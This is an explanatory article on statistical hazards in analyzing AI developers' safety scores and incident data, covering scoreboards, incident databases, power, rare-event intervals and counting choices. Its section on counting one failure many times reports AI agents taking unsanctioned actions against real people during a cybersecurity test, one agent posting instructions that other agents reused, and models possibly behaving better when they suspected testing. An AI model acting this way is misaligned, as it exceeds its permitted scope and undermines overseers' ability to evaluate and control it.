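# Statistical reporting hazards in small-sample analyses of AI developers' safety and incident data

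## AI developers and incidents as statistical data

Statistical reporting hazards are choices in analyzing or publishing data that can make a chance pattern look like a finding. An analyst may choose a model after seeing which one gives a clear answer, drop an inconvenient observation, or publish only one of ten comparisons. These hazards exist in every field that uses data, but they do the most damage where data are scarce, because one company or one decision can then reverse the result. Data on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are scarce. The main published comparisons of AI developers, the companies that build and release AI models, cover nine to sixteen firms each, and the longest-running dates from 2023.

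Regulators, investors and firms that build on AI models want to know from safety and incident data which developers are safer. Researchers want to know whether developers that test more or publish stricter policies go on to have fewer incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, as recorded in a database or disclosed by a company. Policymakers ask whether incidents are becoming more common, and the OECD tracks press coverage for this purpose. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, some with a growing share of the coverage and some with a shrinking share.

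The amount of evidence depends on the unit of analysis, which is whatever counts as one independent observation. In a comparison of developers, or a test of whether careful developers have fewer incidents, the unit is the developer, so there are about a dozen observations. In a test of whether incidents are rising, the unit is usually the year, and only three full calendar years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

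Scoring the same companies on more items does not help much. Nine companies scored on 37 indicators give 333 entries, but a company with a large safety staff will tend to do well on many indicators at once, so the entries carry far less information than 333 independent observations would. A medical researcher can often enlarge a sample by enrolling more patients, but analysts of AI developers cannot increase the number of companies building the most capable models.

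### The scoreboards

A safety score is a grade or number that an outside body gives a developer for its safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, scores nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Staff of the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents up to 3 June and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades by domain, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided what mattered most, with no formula for turning indicators into grades. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, then averaged them within each domain and across the six domains. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 and Mistral lowest with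 0.33.

In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. The companies ranked fourth to eighth scored within a fifth of a grade point of each other, from xAI at 1.17 to Alibaba Cloud at 0.98. By the summer, Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. The companies may well have changed their conduct, but in the same months the institute also added two indicators and a ninth company, and the panel lost two members and gained one. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed, or whether the gap between companies with adjacent ranks is larger than that disagreement.

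One of the two new indicators records major safety incidents and how the company responded to them. A company's incidents now help determine its score, so the 2026 scores and incidents are partly related by construction. This complicates using the scores to test whether safer developers have fewer incidents.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much AI companies disclose. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators covering disclosure about training data, computing power, the model itself and its use after release. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. A developer could earn the points for disclosure by fully describing weak safety testing, so the score is at best a proxy for safety. Some of the groups compared within the 13 contain only two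 or three companies. Among developers that release their models openly, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. The index has only three yearly averages, 37, 58 and 40, which are hard to compare because only six companies appear in all three years and the indicators were revised in the last.

A third scoreboard covers the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. OpenAI scored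 highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%, with a mean of 53.3%. A zero on an indicator means that the team did not find enough public evidence, which is weaker than showing that the company broke the commitment.

Wang and colleagues report two patterns in the companies' total scores. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, average 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies, and the seven companies that signed first average 69.0% against 44.6% for the eight that signed next. These patterns largely overlap, because the seven early signers are the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 36.7%, more like a late signer. Inflection is therefore the only company that can help distinguish early signing from Forum membership.

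SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They measure what each company has committed to in writing, which may differ from what it does in practice.

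| Scoreboard | Developers | Criteria | What the score rates | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | Safety practices, as judged by experts | 0.33 to 2.66 (of 4.3) |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 | 100 | Public disclosure | 14 to 95 (of 100) |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 30 | Public evidence of kept commitments | 13.3% to 83.3% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | 65 | Content of published safety policies | 8% to 34% |

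Pooling the scoreboards enlarges the sample less than the number of entries suggests. The Future of Life Institute's index, the transparency index and the White House scoring together hold 38 entries, but these belong to 24 companies, and only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear on all three. The scoreboards also measure different qualities. IBM leads the transparency index by a wide margin and Meta sits in its middle group, yet Meta scores 66.7% on the White House commitments and IBM 53.3%. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its underlying evidence, so agreement between those two scoreboards is not a fully independent check.

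### The incident databases

The thousands of recorded incidents do not solve the shortage of data, because most of the records begin as news stories and many do not name a developer.

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, relies on human editors. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly press articles. The editors merge articles about the same event into one incident, and they accept or reject it under rules that, according to the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, expand as new kinds of cases come in. What should count as an incident is disputed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024. It also warns that the manual process is slow and draws disproportionately on English-language media, and that the totals for past years keep changing as editors add to them.

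Press coverage therefore strongly affects the counts. In an AI Incident Database (2026) roundup, the editors note that scams using deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) are prominent in their intake because they are prominent in reporting. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) quotes one of the editors, Daniel Atherton, who attributes part of the rise in incidents to closer media attention. Nobody has used these records to measure how large that part is.

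The OECD's monitor is automated. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then label each event that mentions AI as an incident (harm occurred), a hazard (harm could plausibly follow) or unrelated. They label the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the majority label. Another model compares the event with earlier ones and merges duplicates. The system attaches new articles to an event for four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. The OECD does not independently verify the stories.

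The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists about 19,500 incidents and hazards. The Stanford survey reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the human editors recorded in all of 2025. Some of the hazards are forecasts, such as a central bank's warning about cyberattacks. Until November 2024, the monitor relied on an older kind of classifier. In the tests reported in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, that classifier found 90% of true incidents, and 89% of the cases it flagged were correct. The OECD is relabelling the older records with the new method. Until it finishes, any trend line that crosses late 2024 combines counts produced by two different methods.

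The third source, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, takes all of its 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. The team has spot-checked the labels but has not yet systematically validated them, and it advises users to treat trends as indicative. If the tracker and the AI Incident Database show the same rise, this counts as only one piece of evidence because both use the same incidents.

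Many incident records do not identify the developer, which is a large gap when comparing developers. The page on alleged developers in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* states that the developer is unknown for almost half of reported incidents. Booth puts the share at more than a third for incidents since 2023. Entries in the OECD monitor have fields for country, industry and type of harm but not for developer, so no comparable share exists. Any company name appears only in the summary text.

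Developers' names are not missing at random. When a scam spreads on Facebook, Atherton explains in the same article, the press names Meta, but the tool that produced the fake video stays unidentified. Incidents that began with another developer's model can therefore be counted against the platform company instead of that developer. The MIT page lists OpenAI at 14% and Meta at 10% among the most frequently reported developers, a small gap given that nearly half of all records have no named developer.

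Even with a complete list of names, incident counts would be hard to compare across developers because they aren't adjusted for exposure, the amount of use over which incidents could occur. A developer with a hundred times as many users as its rival will probably have more incidents even if its models are safer per conversation. Aviation has long adjusted for exposure by measuring fatalities per passenger mile, and the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in that rate since 1970. The AI databases describe events but record no equivalent of the passenger mile. The OECD offers a substitute, the share of incidents in all AI news, which has fallen while the number of incidents has risen. But the volume of AI news measures attention, which can grow faster or slower than use.

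### Basic statistical terms

**Correlation** is a number between −1 and +1 for how closely two quantities move together. At +1 the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and near 0 there is no straight-line pattern. For two quantities x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, the usual (Pearson) correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where Σ means adding up over all units. Each unit contributes the product of its two distances from the average, so a unit far out on both quantities weighs heavily. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks (first, second, third) in place of the values, which limits the pull of an extreme value.

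**Regression** fits an equation to the data, in the simplest case the line y = a + b·x. The standard method chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The slope b is the expected difference in y between two units that differ by one point in x. An analyst can add predictors, called controls, to compare units that are alike in other respects, such as size. Neither a correlation nor a slope shows that x causes y.

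A **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect and the analyst had fixed the analysis in advance. Suppose someone suspects a coin of favouring heads, tosses it ten times and gets nine heads. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences from a fair coin, 11 have nine heads or more, so the p-value is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. People often mistake this for the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common crooked coins are. Fixing the analysis in advance matters because someone who tosses ten fair coins ten times each and reports only the best result has about a 10% chance of reporting nine heads or more.

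By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A **false positive** is a result declared real when there is no real effect. At that threshold, about one in twenty analyses of pure noise will produce a false positive if researchers make every analysis choice before seeing the data.

A **confidence interval** is a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. If a model fails 10 of 100 independent safety tests, the 95% interval for its true failure rate runs from about 5% to 18%. If it fails 1 of 10, the observed rate is still 10%, but the interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The 95% describes how often the method's intervals contain the true value over many uses, not the probability that a particular computed interval does.

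### An invented example

The eight developers below and their numbers are invented. The safety score runs from 1 to 8, with 8 the best. The incident figures are already divided by exposure, and every incident has a known developer, two advantages that are rare in real data.

| Developer (invented) | Safety score | Incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
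| D | 4 | 7 |
| E | 5 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 5 |
| G | 7 | 3 |
| H | 8 | 12 |

Do higher safety scores go with fewer incidents?

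## What a handful of developers or incidents can show

Across the eight invented developers, the correlation between safety score and incident rate is close to zero, at −0.08, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.74 to 0.66. The data are therefore compatible with high scores going with far fewer incidents or with far more. The interval would be just as wide even if an analyst had written down one analysis in advance, run it once and reported the result, whatever it was.

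### Correlations across developers

To test a correlation r from n developers, statisticians usually convert it into

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and ask how large t would get by chance if the two quantities were unrelated and roughly followed bell curves. With eight developers, t falls outside ±2.447 in 5% of such samples. Solving the formula for r gives the weakest correlation that can reach a p-value below 0.05:

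r = t / √(t² + n − 2) = 2.447 / √(5.99 + 6) ≈ 0.71

The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Safety scores would therefore have to account for half of the variation in incident rates before an analyst could call the relationship statistically significant. The threshold for r falls slowly as developers are added, from 0.67 for the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index to 0.58 for SaferAI's 12, 0.55 for the transparency index's 13 and 0.50 for the 16 that signed the White House commitments.

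A correlation that clears the threshold is still imprecise. Because correlations cannot go beyond 1, their chance variation is lopsided near the ends of the scale, and the usual remedy is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The transformed value has a nearly bell-shaped distribution, with a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.71, z is 0.887. With eight developers the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.447, so the 95% interval for z is 0.887 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or 0.011 to 1.764. Converted back to correlations, the interval is 0.01 to 0.94. An analyst who finds a correlation of 0.71 among eight developers can therefore conclude that the true correlation is probably positive, but can tell very little about its size.

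### Low power and exaggerated results

Suppose safer developers have fewer incidents, and the true correlation between safety and incidents is −0.3. A modest correlation like this is plausible because many things besides a developer's safety practices affect incidents, but nobody has measured it. A study's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when the effect is real. With eight developers, power would be about 11%. With 16 it would be about 20%, and reaching 80%, a common target in medical research, would take about 85 developers.

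Low power also distorts the significant results. Only correlations beyond 0.71 in either direction are significant, so every significant estimate is at least 2.4 times the size of the true correlation of 0.3. Their average size is about 0.79, or 2.6 times the true value, and about 4% have the wrong sign, which would make safer developers look more dangerous.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call an exaggerated effect a type M (magnitude) error and a significant effect in the wrong direction a type S (sign) error. For bell-shaped estimates, they calculate that a study with 80% power exaggerates the effect by only 12% on average. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power drops below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below 10%.

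One of their examples shows that a large sample does not always help. A researcher used a survey of 2,972 people to compare the first-born children of very attractive parents with those of everyone else, and found that 56% of the first group were girls, compared with 48% of the second (p = 0.015). Gelman and Carlin point out that earlier research on births had mostly found differences of about one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average. So even a database with thousands of AI incidents can be too small if the difference between the groups is slight and the labels are noisy.

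Statisticians disagree about how to use these calculations. Gelman (2016) wrote that he would not typically use them himself, because he does not want to summarize evidence by statistical significance. Lakens (2025) found this surprising, since the original article strongly recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique in a psychology methods journal, argues that they do not help researchers design studies or interpret results, and that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size that matters.

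The exaggeration factor is hard to apply to AI safety data because it depends on an assumed true effect, which Gelman and Carlin say should come from outside evidence. No such evidence exists for safety scores and incidents, so the factor of 2.6 is only an illustration. The significance threshold of 0.71 doesn't depend on that assumption. Anyone who thinks the real relationship is modest should expect a significant result from eight developers to overstate it.

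### Comparing two groups of developers

An analyst might compare the incident rates of three developers that publish incident reports with those of five that do not. A permutation test suits such small groups because it does not assume that the rates are normally distributed. The analyst ranks all eight developers by incident rate, then counts how many of the possible ways to label three of them "publishes reports" would separate the groups at least as sharply as the actual labels do.

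There are 56 ways to choose three developers out of eight. The two most extreme outcomes are that the three publishers have the three lowest incident rates or the three highest. The smallest possible two-sided p-value, which counts extremes in both directions, is therefore 2/56, or 0.036. If the publishers have the lowest, second-lowest and fourth-lowest rates, the p-value doubles to 4/56, or 0.071, and the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

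There are 28 ways to divide eight developers into groups of two and six, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value when comparing such groups is 2/28, or 0.071. The comparison therefore can't reach 0.05, however large the difference in incidents. A one-sided test, which counts extremes in only one direction, could reach 1/28, or 0.036. But analysts may use it only if they committed in advance to that direction and to treating a large difference in the other direction as no finding.

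The transparency index's comparison of IBM and AI21 Labs with three other open-release developers is subject to this limit. The two groups differ by 51 points, but there are only ten ways to pick two companies out of five, so the test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.2.

A small sample can still make chance an unlikely explanation when the groups are a little larger and the separation is complete. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum hold the six highest scores among the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. There are 8,008 ways to choose six companies out of 16, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/8,008, or 0.00025. This does not show that joining the Forum improved anyone's conduct, because companies were not assigned to it at random. The members include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which can afford to do more safety work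 than a start-up and to document it better.

### Rare incidents

A developer's serious incidents in a year will often be few enough to count on two hands. The standard model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average is μ events a year, the probability of exactly k events in a year is

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

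An exact 95% confidence interval contains the averages that fit the observed count. For five incidents, it runs from 1.6 to 11.7. If the true average were 1.6, five or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 11.7, five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

| Incidents observed | 95% interval for the true average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
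| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

When the count is zero, only an upper limit is of interest, and analysts often assign the whole 5% error probability to it. If the underlying average is μ, the probability of no events is e^(−μ), and setting this to 0.05 gives μ = 3.0. A developer with no serious incidents this year could therefore have an underlying average of three a year and have been lucky. Similarly, if a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. A hundred clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and claiming a rate below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean tests.

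Comparing two developers is harder still. If they have equal exposure and are equally safe, each incident is as likely to fall on one as on the other, like a coin toss. When all of five incidents fall on the same developer, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level. Six incidents against none is significant, with a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, but seven against one is not, at 0.07. If one developer's incidents drop from six one year to three the next, with unchanged exposure, the p-value is 0.51, meaning that chance would produce a change at least this large about half the time.

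Unequal exposure weakens these comparisons further. If one developer's systems get ten times as much use as the other's and the two are equally safe, each incident has a 10-in-11 chance of involving the larger developer. All six would then involve that developer 56% of the time.

These numbers also show why "no significant difference" is poor evidence that two developers are equally safe. When they have five incidents or fewer between them, no split can be significant, so the test would miss a difference of any size. With three incidents against one and equal exposure, the p-value is 0.63, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about a quarter to more than 150. A company that described this as "no difference from our competitor" would be mistaking a lack of data for evidence of similar safety. To support that claim, it would need to state beforehand what difference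 would matter, such as a doubling of the rate, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin, which is practically impossible with a handful of incidents.

### Counting one failure many times

The calculations above all assume independent observations. Counting several observations from one cause as separate evidence is false replication, which makes a sample look larger than it is.

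In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed that some AI agents (models working on their own over many steps) had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all, and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions targeted real people and organizations outside the test, but the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

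Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. Treating the 19 actions as independent and allowing for the different numbers of runs gives a p-value of about 0.002. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because an agent that has started down an unsanctioned route is likely to take several steps along it. All 19 actions came from only 10 runs, nine by Mythos 5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol.

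The run is therefore a better unit of analysis than the action. Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways the 10 affected runs could have been distributed among the 78, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. This is still below 0.05, but about ten times the p-value from counting actions.

Even 0.02 is too small, because the runs influenced each other. AISI reports that one agent left public messages telling others working on the same challenge how to reuse accounts and materials, and that later agents found and used them. It says the 19 cases cluster into a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained line of activity. AISI's setup had also led some agents to believe wrongly that no permitted solution existed. The AI Incident Database records these events as a single incident, *Incident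 1633*. The same events can therefore count as 19, 10 or 1 in a dataset, and nobody can compute a trustworthy p-value without knowing which runs drew on earlier ones.

The other five models had no recorded unsanctioned actions in the remaining 44 runs, about nine each on average. By the exact version of the rule of three, a model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of 28%. That is higher than the 21% observed for Mythos 5, so a clean record in this test does not show that any one of those models is safer than Mythos 5.

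A new experiment provided better evidence on the models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 varied simulated scenarios at AISI. Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage of unsanctioned behaviour in 60% of samples, against 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the original difference between the two models, but it is much weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI as developers, because two other Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, reached that stage in only 1% and 0% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the newer Anthropic models may have done better partly because they more often suspected they were being tested.

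False replication can also come from scoring each developer on many items. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, give the example of nursing homes, where two residents of the same home tend to have similar opinions of its care. For groups of equal size, the standard correction is

effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

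where N is the total number of observations, m the number per group and ρ the correlation between two observations in the same group. If ρ were 0.3, the 333 entries in the Future of Life Institute's index would say as much about the industry average as 28 independent ones. Adding more indicators for the same nine companies could never raise this above 30, which is nine divided by 0.3.

### When the data cover every developer

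Some researchers object to this reasoning altogether. P-values and confidence intervals describe how far a random sample might differ from the population it came from. If a scoreboard includes every company that builds the most capable models, there is no larger population, and the difference between two groups in the table has no sampling error.

Social scientists have long argued about this problem. Berk, Western and Weiss (1995), in *Statistical Inference for Apparent Populations*, use the term "apparent population" for a dataset that contains all the units there are, where nobody could collect more even in principle. The standard formulas support the objection up to a point. In a simple random sample of n units from a population of N, the standard error of an average is

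SE = √[(1 − n/N) · s²/n]

where s² is the variance, a measure of how much the units differ. Hirschauer and colleagues note that the term 1 − n/N, which textbooks often leave out, halves the standard error when the sample covers 75% of the population. When it covers everything, n equals N and the standard error is zero. On this view, the gap between Forum members and the other signatories needs no significance test, because Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies.

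Defenders of significance tests have several replies. *A brief question about statistical significance*, a post on the website of the textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, gives two common ones. Some researchers treat the data as a draw from a "super-population" of other times, places or people that could have produced them. Others assume that a random process generates the data and could always generate more.

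Critics answer that an imaginary population is too convenient. Hirschauer and colleagues insist that researchers state which population they want to generalize to and how the sample came from it. They cite *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) for the point that treating data as a random sample does not make it one. A super-population of frontier AI developers is especially hard to picture. The dozen or so real ones hire from the same labs, copy each other's methods and respond to the same regulators, so they hardly resemble independent draws.

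A stronger reply is that uncertainty remains even in a fully observed population if the quantity of interest is measured imperfectly, as Sancibrián (2024) shows in *Estimation uncertainty in repeated finite populations*. The usual standard errors are then generally too large but not meaningless, and he proposes a correction for cases with repeated measurements. Safety scores are imperfect measurements, since different experts give the same company different grades. But outsiders cannot apply his correction to the Future of Life Institute's index because the individual grades are confidential.

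When data cover every developer, some questions can be answered without a confidence interval or p-value. Whether Forum members scored higher than other signatories in 2024 is a question about 16 known companies, and their average scores answer it, apart from scoring errors. Incident counts alone cannot show whether one developer is safer than another, because luck affects how many incidents occur. The same developer, with the same models, safeguards and users, could have had two incidents or eight, so an interval for its underlying rate makes sense even when every developer is in the table. The role of statistical inference is hardest to judge when someone claims that safety practices reduce incidents among AI developers in general. An analyst who makes that claim should say whether it covers the same companies next year, future companies or something else. A p-value from today's companies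 cannot settle whether the pattern would hold in those cases.

### Published tests of safety scores against incidents

A search of research preprints found no analysis that relates developers' safety scores to their incidents. The search did not include news or company publications, so such an analysis may exist elsewhere.

Several papers come close to testing safety scores. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with corporate disclosures, drawing on 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, and identifies the organizations that provided or deployed the systems involved. Repeated coding of the providers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.86 to 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A test of safety scores would need this kind of coding, although even consistent coders cannot identify an organization that the press did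 not name.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) started from 1,130 incidents in the AI Incident Database and linked 320 of them to 47 AI vendors, to see whether the vendors' policies for reporting security flaws cover the kinds of problems that occur in practice. The paper compares the topics of the policies and the incidents but does not test whether vendors with better policies have fewer incidents.

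*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adjusts for exposure, but only for the industry as a whole. It compares an index of incidents with an index of use and finds that use is rising substantially faster. The incident index combines actual harms with blocked misuse attempts and lawsuits, and the paper describes its conclusion as directional rather than definitive. A falling industry-wide rate could come from better safeguards at every developer or from growth in low-risk uses. It also cannot show whether the developers with higher scores had fewer incidents.

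## Choices made in counting incidents

Testing whether developers with higher safety scores have fewer incidents requires an incident count for each developer. The analyst has to decide which reports qualify, which describe the same event, when each event happened, which company was responsible, how serious it was and what measure of exposure to divide by. If each of these six decisions has just two defensible answers, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to produce the count. An analyst who knows roughly how the developers compare can reach a preferred result through these choices before fitting any model, perhaps without noticing.

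In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger and colleagues document most of these decisions in detail. They asked whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The team sorted 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies into the same 24 types of risk. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, another edited collection. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. In half of these, neither the filing in force when the incident began nor the next one disclosed the incident's type of risk.

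### Which events count

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of near misses as well as actual harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), who analysed 962 of its incidents in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that the database has no strict definition of harm and that contributors need only give a plausible argument that harm occurred.

Allmendinger and colleagues applied a stricter test to events that appeared only in the OECD monitor. A language model kept such an event only if its summary reported harm that had already occurred and that an AI system had contributed to. Their codebook, the written instructions for labelling, describes no such test for the two edited collections, so a near miss could enter the study through the AI Incident Database but not through the OECD monitor. This probably matters little for a study of company filings, but in a ranking of developers it would penalize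 those whose near misses the editors happened to record.

The definition of an incident also affects a conclusion in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, which suggests that AI vendors were slow to cover AI in their policies for reporting security flaws. The first policy to mention AI dates from late 2018, while public reports of AI incidents go back to 2012. But those incidents include discrimination and misinformation, which few of the policies cover. Only 29% of the incidents fall into the categories closest to the technical flaws that the policies emphasize. The broad definition gives the longest possible delay, because the first technical incident cannot be earlier than the first incident of any kind. The paper cautions that this part of its results is less precise than the rest.

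### Which records describe the same event

To find duplicates, Allmendinger and colleagues grouped records dated within 45 days of each other whose titles and summaries used similar words. A language model then divided each group into separate incidents. It counted a continuing episode involving the same system and company, including any later lawsuits, as one incident, but counted separate occurrences of the same kind individually.

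Under this rule, a chatbot that gives harmful advice to thousands of people over several months can count as one incident, while each crash involving a driver-assistance system counts separately. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes. Counting each crash is reasonable, but it makes carmakers and chatbot developers hard to compare.

When it was unclear whether two records described the same incident, the model kept them separate to avoid erasing an incident, at the risk of leaving a duplicate. In a comparison of developers, this rule would tend to inflate the incident counts of the most famous developers, because more press coverage creates more records and so more chances to miss a duplicate.

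### Which date applies

An incident has at least two dates, the day the harm began and the date a database lists for it. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both, the database date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of them the gap exceeded 485 days.

Suppose a developer adopts stricter testing in July 2025. A harm that began in May and entered a database in September counts against the old policy if incidents are counted by start date, but against the new one if they are counted by entry date. The start date makes more sense for judging the policy, but using it makes recent months look safer than they were because some harms have not yet been recorded. If 117 days is the typical gap between a harm's start and its entry, about half of the harms that began four months ago are still missing from the database.

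The filings study used the start date for the 1,036 of its 1,901 incidents that had one on record, and the database date for the other 865. As a check, the team repeated the analysis using the database date for every incident. This moved 106 incidents into the "previously disclosed" group, because some companies had filed after the harm began but before the database date. The share never disclosed fell only from 50% to 47%, so the main result does not depend on the dating rule.

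### Who is responsible

The AI Incident Database has one field for the developer, which produced the system, and another for the deployer, which was responsible for it in real-world use. Richards and colleagues found that the developer and deployer were the same in almost 45% of incidents and that neither was known in 9.4%. In the remaining 46% or so, the two differ or only one is known. In those cases, the analyst's choice of field determines which company, if any, the incident counts against. If a hotel's booking assistant runs on another company's model and misleads a guest, an analyst could count the incident against the hotel, the model's developer or both.

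Allmendinger and colleagues ignored the databases' labels and identified the responsible organizations from the articles, using definitions in the EU's AI Act. When hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts, the AI Incident Database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers, while the filings study listed only Meta.

The study did not count companies that had only supplied a model for someone else's product. As a check, the team added these suppliers, which brought in 53 more incidents but left the share never disclosed almost unchanged at 50.1%. This check is little help in predicting how the rule would affect a ranking of AI developers, because the sample includes only companies registered with the SEC. That excludes OpenAI, which the team linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

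Requiring a named company also changes the mix of incidents. Malicious use makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but 8% of the 1,901 in the main analysis, while failures and limitations of AI systems rise from 13% to 30%. Much of the change is because 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious-use incidents have no named responsible organization. A developer whose tools are often used by anonymous scammers would look safer in the smaller sample than in the larger one.

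After removing duplicates, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* kept only the incidents it could link to one of the 264 vendors listed by the market-research firm Gartner. These two steps reduced 1,130 incidents to 320, involving 47 vendors, but the paper does not report how many incidents were dropped because they named no company. The other 217 vendors may be safe, little used or absent from the news.

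### How serious, and how broad a category

A plain count gives a misleading image the same weight as a fatal crash. Weighting incidents by severity would fix this if people agreed on how severe each one was. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement, again measured by kappa, was 0.31, which is conventionally considered only "fair". A chart of serious incidents per developer could therefore look quite different with another reviewer.

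The headline result of the filings study depended most on how broad the categories were. The team repeated its matching twice, once with seven broad domains in place of the 24 risk types and once counting the disclosure of any AI harm as a match.

| What counts as a match | All incidents never disclosed | System failures never disclosed | Harms to society never disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
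| Same domain (7) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Allmendinger and colleagues defend the 24 types by arguing that, with broader domains, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to the whole information environment. They also say that their finding holds with broader categories. Companies do disclose system failures more often than harms to society at every level of grouping, but the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then 13 as the categories get broader.

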